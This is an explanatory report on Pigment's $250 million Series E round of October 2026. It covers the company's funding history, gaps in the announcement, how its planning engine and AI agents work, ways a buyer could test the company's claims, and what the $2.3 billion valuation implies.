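# Pigment's $250 million funding round of October 2026

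## What Pigment announced on 21 October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Pigment, a Paris company that sells AI software for business planning, announced that it had raised $250 million in a round that valued the company at $2.3 billion. The Scaleup Europe Fund led the round. The European Commission set up the fund with other investors, and the Swedish firm EQT manages it. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, also planned to invest, but its stake was not yet final, as Stanciuc reported in *Pigment raises $250M at $2.3B valuation in round led by EQT fund* (2026).

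### The company and its business

Enterprise planning is the work of setting a company's budgets, sales targets, hiring and supply plans, and revising them as results come in. A lot of it still happens in spreadsheets. FrenchWeb's *Après un nouveau cap de revenus récurrents, PIGMENT lève 223 millions d’euros* (2026) describes the problem this causes when plans change. If a company recruits earlier than planned, for example, its finance department has to combine figures from human resources, sales and operations. If each of them keeps its own files, somebody has to redo the calculations and check that everyone has used the same data. Pigment sells subscriptions to a shared model instead. When someone changes a hiring date in the model, it updates the payroll and the overall budget, and teams can compare several scenarios before choosing one.

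Pigment now wants AI agents to do much of this work. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps, instead of only answering a question. In an example from Pigment (2025), sales in North America fall behind while those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa run ahead, and an agent simulates different regional strategies to bring the worldwide result back on course.

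Eléonore Crespo and Romain Niccoli founded Pigment in 2019 and run it as co-chief executives. According to Pigment (2021), Crespo had been a data analyst at Google and then an investor at Index Ventures, a European venture capital firm. Niccoli had co-founded the advertising technology company Criteo, which listed on Nasdaq in 2013, and had been its chief technology officer. Pigment's customers include Danone, Siemens, Unilever and the AI companies Anthropic and ElevenLabs.

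### Six rounds since 2020

A private company has no shares on a stock exchange, so it raises money by selling new shares to chosen investors in rounds, which are customarily labeled with letters. A Series E is the fifth lettered round, but Pigment's is the sixth round it has announced, because a "B+" came between the B and the C. The lead investor in each round negotiates the price and terms and usually invests the most.

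The amount and lead investor for the Series A come from Tech.eu (2020), a trade publication. Pigment announced the next four rounds itself: the Series B in its 2021 release, the B+ in Pigment (2022), the Series C in Pigment (2023), and the Series D in *Pigment announces $145 million Series D funding round*, a post by the founders, Crespo and Niccoli (2024).

| Round | Date | Sum | Lead investor |
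|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 3 December 2020 | $25.9 million | Blossom Capital |
| Series B | 15 November 2021 | $73 million | Greenoaks |
| Series B+ | 29 September 2022 | $65 million | IVP and Meritech Capital |
| Series C | 8 June 2023 | $88 million | ICONIQ Growth |
| Series D | 4 April 2024 | $145 million | ICONIQ Growth |
| Series E | 21 October 2026 | $250 million | Scaleup Europe Fund |

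The five earlier rounds add up to $396.9 million, so the new one is a little under two-thirds of that sum. After the B+, SiliconANGLE's *Planning startup Pigment raises $65M for product development and expansion* (2022) cited a Crunchbase total of $163.9 million, which matches the sum of the first three rows. In June 2023 Pigment put its total at $248 million, slightly less than the $251.9 million in the first four rows. Rounding or exchange rates could explain the difference.

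Pigment's first five rounds each came less than a year after the one before, but it then went two and a half years without announcing another. A long gap can mean that a company had enough cash, or that it was waiting for a price it liked. Pigment's growth fits the first explanation, since Fortune (2026) reported in March that its recurring revenue had doubled for a third year running. But growth can also use up cash, and without figures for profit or loss an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

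### The terms

Pigment (2026) announced in its press release that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. The valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone has offered for the whole company.

Pigment's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day, passed $100 million earlier in 2026, double its level a year before. This was the release's only figure for the size of the business. ARR is neither the revenue a company books over a year nor its profit, as FrenchWeb warns.

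Besides the lead, World Innovation Lab (WIL), a fund with bases in the United States and Japan, was the only new investor. Four existing investors, Greenoaks, ICONIQ, IVP and Meritech, put in more money. As the table above shows, these are all the firms that led Pigment's earlier rounds from the Series B onward. Blossom Capital, which led the Series A, wasn't named as a buyer this time, and neither were Felix Capital and Sandberg Bernthal Venture Partners, which both took part in the Series D. All three may still hold their shares.

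The return of four existing investors is some evidence of Pigment's value, since shareholders usually see more of a company's accounts than outsiders do. But they also gain when a new round raises the price of shares they already hold, so a price negotiated by a new investor is better evidence. ICONIQ Growth was already a shareholder from the Series C when it led the Series D, whereas neither the company nor the press lists the Scaleup Europe Fund among Pigment's earlier backers. However, the fund has a public purpose as well as a financial one, because it exists partly to keep fast-growing European technology companies from having to raise money abroad.

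Crespo said that Pigment plans to bring several Asian investors into this round to support its expansion in the region, according to 金融界's *英伟达看中的法国AI公司Pigment融资2.5亿美元 叫板微软办公软件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. *Pigment, soutenue par Nvidia, lève 250 M$ pour défier Microsoft* (Nacer, 2026), a French summary of her interview on the television programme Bloomberg Tech, also says that she is looking for investors in Asia. The round was therefore, in some sense, still open on the day of the announcement. It is unclear whether later investors would add to the $250 million or fill a part of it that Pigment had already counted.

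Stanciuc reports that most of the money will go into research and hiring engineers. They will work on Graphite, Pigment's own computing engine, which recalculates a plan when a figure changes, and on agents that can carry out whole planning tasks. FrenchWeb also lists expansion into new countries. Neither report gives amounts for these uses, and the company could change its plans.

Still, the Series E is the first of these rounds in which the computing engine comes near the top of the list. In 2021 Pigment wanted to hire staff to meet demand and expand in the United States and Europe. In 2023 it expected to grow its workforce by 25% by the end of the year, across sales, partnerships and product teams. In 2024 the founders promised better scenario planning, more generative AI and larger customer support teams on both continents. The new emphasis suits a company that expects agents to do more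 of the calculating, but it also means much of the money goes toward a product that does not yet fully exist.

### Where the accounts differ

Most of the coverage appeared within a few hours and gives the same sum, valuation and lead investor. Some of the differences in detail are due to publication times and time zones. 金融界 published its report at 08:42 on 21 October, presumably Beijing time, about five hours before Pigment's release, which is timed at 2 a.m. in New York (2 p.m. in Beijing). The report said the announcement would come on "Tuesday". It was still Tuesday evening in New York when the report appeared, but the announcement came on Wednesday morning in Paris.

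The Chinese text is probably based on interviews that Pigment and EQT gave in advance. It cites the Chinese news service Zhitong Finance, but it seems to come originally from a Bloomberg story, because it shares two distinctive points with Nacer's summary of the Bloomberg interview: the rivalry with Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint, and the search for Asian investors. It is therefore useful for what Crespo said but less reliable for the final list of investors.

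Greenoaks almost certainly took part in the round, although 金融界 leaves it out and names ICONIQ, IVP and Meritech as the returning investors. Stanciuc includes Greenoaks, as does EconoTimes' *Pigment Secures $250 Million as Investors Value It at $2.3 Billion* (2026), which attributes the full list to Pigment itself. Pigment knows who bought its shares, and it would be reckless to name a well-known fund that had not invested.

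Nvidia's investment was still only planned when Pigment announced the round. In the sub-headline of its release, Pigment (2026) separated the investors who were taking part from "a planned investment from NVIDIA", and EconoTimes reported that Nvidia also spoke only of a plan. Other coverage treats Nvidia as an investor. 金融界 counts it as a participant alongside World Innovation Lab, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced the investment during a visit to France the week before. Nacer's headline describes Pigment as "soutenue par Nvidia" (backed by Nvidia). Because the planned investment could still shrink, be delayed or fall through, this report counts six investors as of 21 October: the Scaleup Europe Fund, World Innovation Lab and the four returning firms.

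A third discrepancy concerns Pigment's contract with L'Oréal, the French cosmetics group. In the Chinese version, L'Oréal is rolling Pigment out to its 95,000 employees as a tool for planning pay, which suggests that all of them will log in. According to FrenchWeb, L'Oréal chose Pigment to replace its payroll planning tool, and the plan covers more than 95,000 employees. Stanciuc's wording agrees with FrenchWeb's. The figure therefore refers to the people whose salaries the software helps to plan. Presumably far fewer people will use it, and a reader who confused the two groups could badly overrate the contract.

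Nacer's headline and the Chinese one both present the round as a challenge to Microsoft, and Pigment does want to replace spreadsheets. But Crespo is also going after customers of SAP, Oracle, IBM and Anaplan, which all sell planning software. Pigment said in *On the Path to $100M*, a March 2026 release, that 56% of its new customers over the previous year had moved from "legacy vendors", meaning older suppliers of such software. If that is right, taking customers from direct competitors is probably a bigger part of how Pigment wins business than replacing Excel.

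### What Pigment left out

Stanciuc, EconoTimes and 金融界 do not report how much any single investor contributed, so the Scaleup Europe Fund's share of the $250 million is unknown. As lead investor, it presumably contributed the most.

They don't mention the rights attached to the new shares either. In late rounds investors often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company. Suppose that the $2.3 billion valuation includes the new money, so that $250 million buys about 11% of the company, and that a buyer later pays $1 billion for the whole company. Ordinary shares would return about $109 million to the new investors. Shares with a simple right to repayment would return the full $250 million, leaving the rest for everyone else. Investors with that protection can therefore accept a higher valuation.

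It is also unclear whether Pigment will receive all of the money. In some rounds, part of the sum buys existing shares from founders, employees or early investors, and that part goes to the sellers instead of funding research. The announcement doesn't give Pigment's profit or loss either, so outsiders can't work out how long the money will last.

It is unclear whether the $250 million includes the money Nvidia intends to invest. If it does, Pigment announced some of the total before Nvidia had made a final commitment. Otherwise, Nvidia's investment would bring the round above $250 million.

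| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $250 million | Whether this includes Nvidia's money; each investor's cheque |
| Valuation | $2.3 billion | Whether this includes the new money |
| Investors | Scaleup Europe Fund (lead), World Innovation Lab, Greenoaks, ICONIQ, IVP, Meritech; Nvidia as a planned investor | The Asian investors Crespo hopes to add |
| Shares | New shares in a Series E | The rights they carry; any sale of existing shares |
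| Finances | ARR above $100 million | Profit or loss |
| Use of the money | Research, engineers, Graphite, agents | The amount for each |

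## How Pigment's planning software works and how to test its AI claims

Most of the new money is meant to go to Graphite and the agents. A good first step in judging them is to follow one calculation from start to finish.

### One raise in spreadsheets and in a shared model

A company might plan its salary costs with a single rule: salary cost = headcount × average pay. If it has four roles (engineers, salespeople, support staff and accountants) in three regions (Europe, North America and Asia) and plans 12 months ahead, the rule gives 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 salary costs, each with its own headcount and average pay.

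Twenty of the engineers work in Europe and earn an average of €6,000 a month. In spring the company decides to raise their pay by 5% from July.

| Engineers in Europe | Each month, January to June | Each month, July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 20 | 20 |
| Average pay | €6,000 | €6,300 |
| Salary cost | €120,000 | €126,000 |

The raise changes six of the 144 salary costs and adds €36,000 to the year's total.

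Suppose human resources keeps pay in one spreadsheet and finance keeps the budget in another, where someone pasted the pay figures in January. When human resources changes its six cells, the budget stays €36,000 too low until someone sends the new figures and someone else pastes them in. Even then, if an accountant once typed €120,000 over the formula for September, that cell won't change. The total will rise by only €30,000, and few people would notice the error because the total did go up.

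Excel is only part of the problem. Within a single well-made workbook, it recalculates every cell that depends on the one that changed, just as a planning system does. The trouble comes from keeping several copies of the same figure and from writing formulas cell by cell, as people usually do in spreadsheets. A rule covering 144 figures then exists 144 times and can break in any of them.

In Pigment the company would set up three metrics (named blocks of figures or formulas) called Headcount, Average pay and Salary cost. Each varies by role, region and month, which planners call its dimensions. Somebody writes the formula for Salary cost once, and the engine applies it to all 144 combinations. When human resources changes the six pay figures, the six salary costs and any totals that include them update for everyone. If the company opened a fourth region, each metric would gain 48 figures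 without anyone writing a new formula.

A shared formula also spreads mistakes. If someone enters yearly pay where monthly pay belongs, all 144 figures will be wrong. An error that large is easy to spot, but a formula that leaves out the employer's social security contributions gives plausible but wrong figures throughout. A shared model's quality therefore depends heavily on who writes and who checks its formulas, and at Pigment's customers, AI agents increasingly write them.

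### What Graphite has to do

Any laptop can recalculate 144 figures, but real models are much larger. *Advanced Calculation Engines*, a product page from Pigment's rival Anaplan, includes a screenshot of a model with 85,841,543 filled cells. Recalculating a model of that size after every edit would take too long, so the engine needs a record of which metrics feed which. When average pay changes, it can then update salary cost, total payroll and forecast profit without recalculating the marketing budget. In the example, that means recalculating only six salary costs and the totals above them.

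An engine also has to keep scenarios separate. If the finance director wants to see what an 8% raise would cost, the answer (€57,600 instead of €36,000) shouldn't overwrite the plan the board approved. The engine also has to control who sees what, so that a manager for Europe sees only 48 of the 144 figures. Salary plans are especially sensitive because if the company has only one accountant in Asia, the average pay for that role there is that person's salary.

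*Graphite* (Jackson, 2026), a post by a product marketing manager at Pigment, gives the company's account of how its engine meets these needs. Earlier planning systems, Jackson writes, load all their data into one machine's memory, which limits the size of a model. Graphite separates storage from computing and spreads calculations over several machines in the cloud, and Pigment adds capacity when many people are working at once. The engine also prioritizes calculations so that people can keep reading reports while a large recalculation runs. Pigment stores each piece of data once for all teams, and access controls and scenarios are built into the system.

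Jackson doesn't explain how Graphite tracks dependencies, or whether it recalculates only the figures that a change affects. Pigment advertises that users can change an assumption once and "see updates propagate everywhere", which describes only the result. Jackson also gives no timings, so a reader can't tell how long a model of a given size takes to update or how many people can use it before it slows down. A buyer would have to test the post's claim of "no limit to your data" with a copy of its own largest model.

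Some of the software's limits are public. Lokad, a competitor that sells supply chain software, reviewed Pigment's documentation and engineering articles and found that calculations which carry a result from one period to the next, such as stock that depends on last month's stock, can link at most ten metrics. It also found that Pigment's target after a disaster is to restore service within six hours and lose no more than 24 hours of data, which could be a day's work for a whole finance department in the last week of a budget round.

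Pigment documents a weakness in its access control that matters more when agents are in use. According to Lokad, formulas can help decide who may see restricted data. Someone who can edit such a formula could therefore open the data to others, even without any authority over security. Pigment's remedy is to keep these formulas in a folder that only authorized users can open. That should work as long as the customer finds every formula that belongs there, which gets harder when an agent is writing new ones every day.

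### From a request to a finished metric

Customers could use three kinds of agent in October 2026, according to Pigment (2026). The Modeler Agent builds metrics and formulas. The Analyst Agent looks for patterns in the data and writes reports, and users can schedule it to repeat a task. Custom Agents follow instructions that the customer writes. In March 2025, Pigment also announced a Planner Agent that would compare forecasts and recommend one. Pigment's product page *Unlock the promise of agentic AI*, which the company updated after the funding round, still lists it as "Coming soon", and EconoTimes found no launch date.

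The Modeler Agent is therefore the best guide to what the software can do today. Previeux (2026), in *From mind to model, fast*, the launch post by Pigment's head of product strategy, argued that planning gets stuck because building a model takes knowledge of the business and of the software, and few people have both. The agent is supposed to supply the knowledge of the software. In the salary example, the steps in Pigment's *Run the Modeler Agent* (2026), a help page, would go roughly like this:

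1. An analyst types a request, such as "Calculate salary cost by role, region and month", and can attach files or a photograph of a sketch.
2. The analyst chooses a mode. In "Ask" mode the agent answers questions and changes nothing. "Build" mode suits single tasks, and "Plan & Build" suits longer ones.
3. The agent may come back with questions, for instance whether pay includes bonuses. It then produces a plan, which might be to reuse the existing lists of roles and regions, create a metric and write its formula.
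4. The analyst corrects the plan in the chat and approves it.
5. The agent carries out the plan and stops for approval at certain points. For a new formula, the analyst can first run it in a preview window, then accept, edit or reject it.
6. The finished metric appears in the model, and the agent can add a page of charts and tables to display it.

The AI model writes the formula and the planning engine calculates the results, so a mistake is more likely to be in the formula (the wrong pay figure, a missing region) than in the arithmetic. The Analyst Agent, by contrast, can write Python programs to analyze the data. Lokad, a competitor, reports that Pigment runs each program in a sealed environment without network access or passwords. It rates Pigment highly for this, and its praise probably deserves some extra weight because the two companies compete.

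Pigment has a separate forecasting feature called Predictions. A user selects a metric with some history, such as monthly sales. According to Lokad, the software tests several forecasting models on the last 20% of that history and selects one. It then produces a central forecast with upper and lower bounds that should contain the real figure 95% of the time. The candidates include Facebook's Prophet and Amazon's Chronos-2, which predict future values in a series of numbers and are not chatbots.

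Pigment (2026) stated in February that its conversational agents use OpenAI's models, without naming a version, and that OpenAI neither keeps customers' data nor trains on it. On its product page, Pigment denies in one answer that it uses customer data to train its agents, but in another it describes them as "trained on your business data". Most likely, the agents look up a customer's data when they respond, but a buyer should get that in the contract. The missing version number also matters because, if Pigment switches to another model, the agents may perform better or worse than they did in a customer's earlier tests.

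### Who approves the work

According to Pigment, the Modeler Agent normally makes changes only after a user has approved its plan. But users can turn on an "Auto-accept actions" setting, which Pigment says lets the agent continue past the usual approval points and ask for consent only before deletions. A customer that relies on human approval should find out who can use this setting.

Approval matters because the agent's changes are hard to undo. Pigment records them in a history under the name of the person who ran the agent, but it takes more than an undo button to reverse them. Lokad found that customers can usually restore daily backups from the previous seven days, but the old version is restored as a separate object, and someone may have to copy its data into the live model. Many companies review their budgets closely once a month, so the last good backup may be gone by the time somebody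 notices a bad formula.

Large customers can use Pigment's Test & Deploy feature to try out changes before they reach the live plan. In applications managed with Test & Deploy, the Modeler Agent works only in "Ask" mode, so it can explain and suggest but not build. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the customers with the strictest controls get the least from the agent.

Pigment's help page also says that what the agent builds reflects the access rights of the person in the chat, and warns that the software doesn't check those rights again when other people view the result. A manager with access only to Europe who asked for the company's salary cost would get 48 of the 144 figures, and a colleague could mistake them for the full total. It may be worse when the person in the chat has full access, because the warning, read literally, means the agent could build a table that shows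 salaries to people who shouldn't see them. It's worth testing both cases before anyone loads salary data, which would take two test accounts and ten minutes.

Crespo told Hall in *Pigment co-CEO Eléonore Crespo wants to give CFOs superpowers* (2026) that AI agents are "more auditable than a human being". She has a point, since an agent leaves a written plan and a log, which a hurried analyst may not. But a log helps only if somebody reads it, and a fully documented formula can still be wrong. Previeux was more careful when Pigment launched its tool for generating forms and presentations in September. SiliconANGLE's *Pigment launches AI-generated interfaces to broaden business planning* (2026) quotes him as saying that Pigment asks users to verify the results because "there is no 100% guarantee that something built by AI will work".

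### What the 85% figure counts

Pigment claims that its agents create 85% of the new metrics on its platform, Stanciuc reports. The Modeler Agent only launched in March 2026, and customers can still build metrics by hand, so this is good evidence that they use the agent. EconoTimes reports that 84% of Pigment's accounts use AI every week, although one question from one employee might be enough for an account to count.

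The 85% figure measures only use, however. It is a count of objects, so a small helper metric counts as much as the one used to set how many people to hire. Suppose an agent splits a salary budget into 17 small metrics for raises, bonuses and currencies, and an analyst then writes three that set the hiring plan. The agent has created 85% of the new metrics, even though the analyst made the important decisions. If the model already contained 1,000 metrics, the agent's 17 would be less than 2% of the total.

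The count also doesn't show whether the metrics are correct or whether anyone keeps them. If an agent gets a formula wrong twice before getting it right, and creates a new metric each time, the count may rise by three for one usable metric. Lokad also says that unnecessary metrics add to the work of maintaining a model.

Some of Pigment's newer features could raise the 85% figure without any customer trusting the agent more. The Modeler Agent can now turn uploaded Excel files into a model with data and formulas, according to Pigment. A company that converts its old spreadsheets this way would create hundreds of "agent-made" metrics from rules its own staff wrote years ago. In September, Pigment also introduced a free trial in which AI builds a starter model from the user's description, SiliconANGLE reported. It is unclear whether the figure includes trial accounts.

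On 8 October, less than two weeks before the funding announcement, Pigment put the agent's share of new "metrics and formulas" at 70%, according to Lokad. This figure and the 85% for metrics may cover different periods. If they cover the same period, and we assume for simplicity that customers created as many formulas as metrics, the agent's share of new formulas would be only 55%, because the average of 85% and 55% is 70%. The share of formulas would be the more interesting number because formulas contain the logic of a plan.

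A customer gave a more modest estimate in March. In a testimonial that Pigment published, Zane Olfert, a finance manager at the software company ClickUp, said that the agent handles "the 25-50% of the upfront structure that usually takes hours to build". That isn't a measurement either, and the agent may well have improved since. But Olfert estimated a share of the work, which is closer to what a buyer pays for.

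Pigment could probably settle most of these doubts itself. To calculate the 85%, it must already record whether a person or an agent created each metric. The same records should show how many of the agent's metrics users deleted, rewrote or never opened again.

### What a buyer should measure

The most useful test has a known answer. A company could give the agent the raw data behind last year's salary budget and a plain request, then compare the result with the budget its finance department has already checked. The company should count wrong metrics rather than wrong cells, since one bad formula produces 144 bad figures. The test should also include a few awkward cases, such as a mid-year raise or a region that pays in another currency.

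Small error rates matter because metrics build on one another. If a profit forecast depends on 20 metrics, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A short test can't rule out small error rates, since an agent that gets 6% of metrics wrong would pass 50 tests in a row about one time in 22.

The agent can make some mistakes and still be worth buying, because people also make mistakes in formulas. It needs to do better than the company's own modelers, or equally well in less time. The fairest test is to assign similar tasks at random, half to modelers with the agent and half to modelers without it.

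Pigment has the most evidence for its claims about speed. Unilever's North American business took 25 days to build and launch an application for planning overheads, compared with an estimated four to six months without the agent, according to Pigment figures cited by Lokad. The Deep View, a newsletter about AI, reported that the finance team at Carta, an American software company, cut the time to build a model from a week to two days. At a workshop with Uber, the agent turned a photograph of a whiteboard into an application in about an hour. Previeux told SiliconANGLE that this might otherwise have taken several weeks.

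These are real companies with named projects, and the AI probably does save time. But the slower time in the Unilever and Uber cases was estimated rather than measured, and nobody has said how many errors the finished models contained. A better test would time the whole job, from the request to a plan that a second person has checked. If the agent finishes in an hour and the checking takes three days, the saving is much smaller than the demonstration suggests. Other delays have nothing to do with software. A planning director at Danone, quoted by Pigment, used to set aside two weeks every summer for the strategic plan and can now do it in a day, but only "if everyone sends their inputs on time".

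Some mistakes appear only after people start using a plan, so after about three months the buyer should also count how many of the agent's metrics someone has deleted, rewritten or replaced. Some of those changes will reflect ordinary change in the business, so the buyer needs the same figure for metrics that people built as a comparison. The history of changes should contain the raw data, and the Modeler Agent can search it and list unused items.

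Pigment has published forecasting test results that are more useful than most marketing. The score compares a model's error with that of a simple rule that repeats the figure from the same point in the last season (last July's sales for this July, for example). The rule scores 1, and lower is better. In the results Lokad reproduces, Chronos-2 scored 0.718 on daily figures over a year and 0.900 on weekly ones. On monthly figures it scored 1.102, about 10% worse than the simple rule, while TimesFM 2.5, a forecasting model from Google, scored 0.981.

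Most companies budget by month, so the monthly result matters most for Pigment's core business. It doesn't measure the whole feature, because the software chooses among several models for each series and may not pick Chronos-2. The test data also came from typical business series, not from Pigment's customers. A buyer should test the model on its own figures, using months the model hasn't seen, and compare the results with both the finance team's forecast and last year's number, which costs nothing to use.

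### Older planning systems

Shared models existed before Pigment. IBM's planning software stores figures in a "cube", a table with many dimensions such as location, time, scenario and version. IBM's *Forecast cube overview* describes an application in which the cube keeps actual results, which nobody can alter, separate from forecasts. Anaplan promotes a "deterministic" engine, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, and combines it with AI forecasting. Oracle's *Understanding the Analytic Calculation Engine Classes* describes a similar arrangement in PeopleSoft, an older family of Oracle business software, which recalculates a model when a user saves a change. All three companies' products could handle the raise for the European engineers.

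SAP's advantage is that many large companies already run their accounts and payroll on its software, so its planning tool has easier access to their data. Pigment seems to accept that companies will keep these systems. It hopes to build agents that run on top of them and handle accounting and human resources tasks, according to 金融界.

Besides Excel, Microsoft offers a planning tool that it describes as having its own cube, a model editor and a process for approving changes. Companies that still plan in Excel are an opportunity for Pigment, but they are already Microsoft customers. Those that want to stop emailing spreadsheets could move to a shared model without leaving Microsoft.

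Competitors' comparisons with Pigment are sales material, but they show where each company expects to win. IBM concedes that Pigment "can be a viable option" and stresses its own record, performance and security. Workday, which sells the planning product Adaptive Planning, objects that Pigment offers development environments but no separate sandbox, a copy of the system where customers can try things safely. That objection is worth raising with Pigment because the Modeler Agent makes permanent changes.

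Pigment claims that its engine handles large planning models better than these rivals' products do, and that its agent makes such models quicker to build. Outsiders will find the first claim hard to assess without timings for Graphite. The claim about the agent has better support, from the customers' accounts and from how much the agent is used. But Pigment gets its AI models from OpenAI, and competitors can license strong models too. If Pigment keeps a lead, it will more likely be because the agent fits the planning software well than because of the underlying AI model.

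### Planning without planning software

A company could instead skip planning software entirely, give a general AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code access to its files, and ask for a salary budget. The agent could read the spreadsheets from human resources and finance, notice that their pay figures don't match, write a program to combine them and produce a new forecast. After the raise in July, it could find every copy of the old figure and update it. The company would pay for the AI it used, but not for a subscription to a planning platform.

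Pigment's own success stories strengthen this argument. If an agent can turn a whiteboard sketch into a working application in an hour, customers may wonder how much of the work depended on Pigment. Business software has long kept customers partly because switching is slow and expensive, and agents make switching easier. The Modeler Agent can convert Excel files into a Pigment model, and another company's agent might soon convert a Pigment model for use in other software.

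An agent still needs reliable data. If three files give three different figures for an engineer's pay, an agent can spot the conflict, but it can't tell from the files alone which figure the company has agreed to use. Somebody has to decide, and everyone, including the next agent, has to be able to find that decision in the same place. An agent that can open every file can also read every salary, and it could reveal one to the wrong person. A planning system has rules to control access, even if Pigment's have gaps.

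This is a good argument for having a shared, controlled model but a weaker one for buying Pigment's, because a capable agent could also help a company set up an ordinary database with access rules and a log of changes. The company would then have no supplier to maintain the system, fix its security holes and provide support when the budget is due. Such a supplier is worth a lot to a large business, though a small one with 144 salary costs might reasonably do without.

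The Deep View treats Anthropic's use of Pigment as a sign that AI agents won't replace all business software. This is some evidence, since few companies are better placed to build their own planning tool with AI. But a fast-growing company may buy software simply because its engineers are needed for other work, and that could change as building software gets cheaper.

Pigment says customers can also use outside assistants, such as Claude and ChatGPT, to read their Pigment data and build in their Pigment models. The assistants connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. The Deep View calls this "a smart hedge", since Pigment stays useful whichever assistant people choose. However, customers pay for AI use inside Pigment with credits, as SiliconANGLE reported, and when they do the same work in ChatGPT or Claude, some of that money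 is likely to go to OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

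## What the $2.3 billion valuation implies

The $2.3 billion valuation is at most 23 times Pigment's ARR. That multiple would be high for a company growing at an ordinary pace, but Pigment says its ARR has doubled every year since 2023, and two more years of doubling would make the valuation look modest. Whether the valuation is reasonable therefore depends mostly on growth, which outsiders can verify only in part.

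### What $250 million buys

A pre-money valuation is a company's value just before new investors put their money in. A post-money valuation adds the new money. Pigment and the press don't say which kind the $2.3 billion figure is, though the new investors' share depends on it.

| | If $2.3 billion is post-money | If $2.3 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $2.05 billion | $2.3 billion |
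| New money | $250 million | $250 million |
| Value after the round | $2.3 billion | $2.55 billion |
| New money's share of the company | 10.9% | 9.8% |

The $2.3 billion valuation is more likely post-money than pre-money. Companies like to quote the larger number, and if $2.3 billion were the pre-money value, Pigment could have announced $2.55 billion. The calculations below therefore assume that the valuation is post-money and that the whole $250 million bought new shares.

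If the $2.3 billion valuation is post-money, someone who owned 1% of Pigment before the round now owns about 0.89%. The stake is worth $20.5 million on paper both before and after, because it is a smaller share of a company with $250 million more in cash. If the valuation is pre-money, the same stake is worth $23 million.

### Why ordinary shares may be worth less

These calculations assume every share is worth as much as the ones the new investors bought. If those are preferred shares, with a right to be repaid first, the headline valuation can overstate the value of ordinary shares.

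Suppose Pigment is equally likely to be sold for $2.3 billion or $500 million. New investors with a simple right to repayment would get $250 million either way, as 10.9% of the higher price or as repayment at the lower one. Ignoring the wait for a sale, $250 million is therefore a fair price for their shares. Dividing that by 10.9% gives the headline valuation of $2.3 billion, but the average sale price is only $1.4 billion.

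Employees, who usually hold ordinary shares or options on them, could do even worse. Pigment's earlier investors put in $396.9 million. If they have the same protection as the new investors, the two groups would be owed $646.9 million before ordinary shareholders got anything, so a $500 million sale would leave ordinary shareholders with nothing. If that sale and an outcome at the headline price were equally likely, ordinary shares would be worth half the headline price on average.

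The example is deliberately harsh. The more likely Pigment is to sell for well over $2.3 billion, the less the protection is worth, and preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company lists on a stock exchange. For a fast-growing company, the gap is probably much smaller than half. Still, anyone offered Pigment shares as part of their pay would do better to ask for the company's last formal valuation of its ordinary shares than to rely on the headline valuation.

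### The revenue multiple

The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by ARR. If ARR is just over $100 million, the multiple is just under 23. At $200 million it would be 11.5.

The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Pigment described itself as "approaching" $100 million in its release of 4 March 2026, and in October Stanciuc said it had passed that mark "earlier this year". If ARR was $100 million in early March and kept doubling every year, it would have reached about $155 million by 21 October, a multiple of about 15. If it grew at 50% a year instead, it would have reached about $129 million, a multiple of about 18.

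Pigment announced a milestone it had passed months earlier instead of its current ARR, which is a little odd because a company at $155 million has an obvious reason to say so. Pigment may be waiting for the next round number, as private companies often do, but an investor shouldn't assume ARR is $155 million without seeing the current figure.

When comparing companies, analysts often subtract a company's cash from its valuation, because a buyer would get the cash too. Subtracting the new $250 million leaves $2.05 billion for Pigment's business itself, or at most 20.5 times ARR. Any cash left from earlier rounds would lower both figures further.

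### How the price has changed since 2023

The Series D in April 2024 valued Pigment at more than $1 billion, according to Sifted's *‘We can’t exist only in Europe’* (2025). Crespo had never confirmed the figure, but the French president, Emmanuel Macron, congratulated the company on LinkedIn as a "new unicorn", meaning a private company worth at least $1 billion.

The valuation is therefore at most 2.3 times what it was two and a half years earlier. The share price has risen less, because part of the increase is the new money. If both valuations are post-money, the company was worth at least $1 billion after the Series D and $2.05 billion before the new investment, so the price of a Series D share has at most slightly more than doubled. That is a gain of no more than about a third a year, and any new shares issued to employees in between would reduce it.

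Warnock (2023), in *French startup star Pigment raises $70m round from ICONIQ*, cited sources who put Pigment's Series C valuation at $850 million and its ARR at roughly $10 million, a multiple of 85. The leak wasn't exact, since it put the round at $70 million and Pigment announced $88 million about three weeks later.

Pigment hasn't published its ARR for either date, but we can estimate it by assuming that ARR was $100 million in early March 2026 and doubled every year before and after.

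| Round | Valuation | ARR if it doubled every year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series C, spring 2023 | $850 million (leaked) | about $14 million | about 59 |
| Series D, April 2024 | more than $1 billion | about $26 million | at least 38 |
| Series E, October 2026 | $2.3 billion | about $155 million | about 15 |

On these assumptions, ARR grew nearly sixfold between the Series D and the Series E while the valuation grew at most 2.3 times, so the ARR multiple fell by about 60% or more. Even if ARR were still $100 million in October, the multiple would have fallen from at least 38 to 23.

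This makes the new price look less extravagant than the old ones. Investors in 2023 and 2024 paid for growth that hadn't happened yet, and much of the growth since then has gone toward justifying the prices they paid. Investors in 2026 can't count on the multiple holding steady either. If it falls by 60% again over the next two and a half years, ARR will have to reach two and a half times its current level just to keep the valuation where it is.

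### What "doubled" means

ARR can be much higher than booked revenue. A customer paying $10,000 a month adds $120,000 to ARR as soon as the subscription starts. If it starts in November, Pigment books only $20,000 of revenue that calendar year. ARR normally excludes one-off fees, such as payment for setting up a model.

Companies have some freedom in how they calculate ARR. Some count a contract from the day the customer signs it, even if the service starts months later. Some count the full price of a subscription that begins with a discount. Pigment also has to decide how to treat the credits that customers buy for AI use, since these purchases can vary widely from month to month. Pigment hasn't said how it handles any of this, and a change of method could increase its ARR without any new sales.

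Pigment had already completed the doubling it announced in October. Going by the dates in EconoTimes, it started from about $50 million in early 2025. The claim doesn't cover the months between passing $100 million and the funding round, so it would still be true if growth had slowed over the summer.

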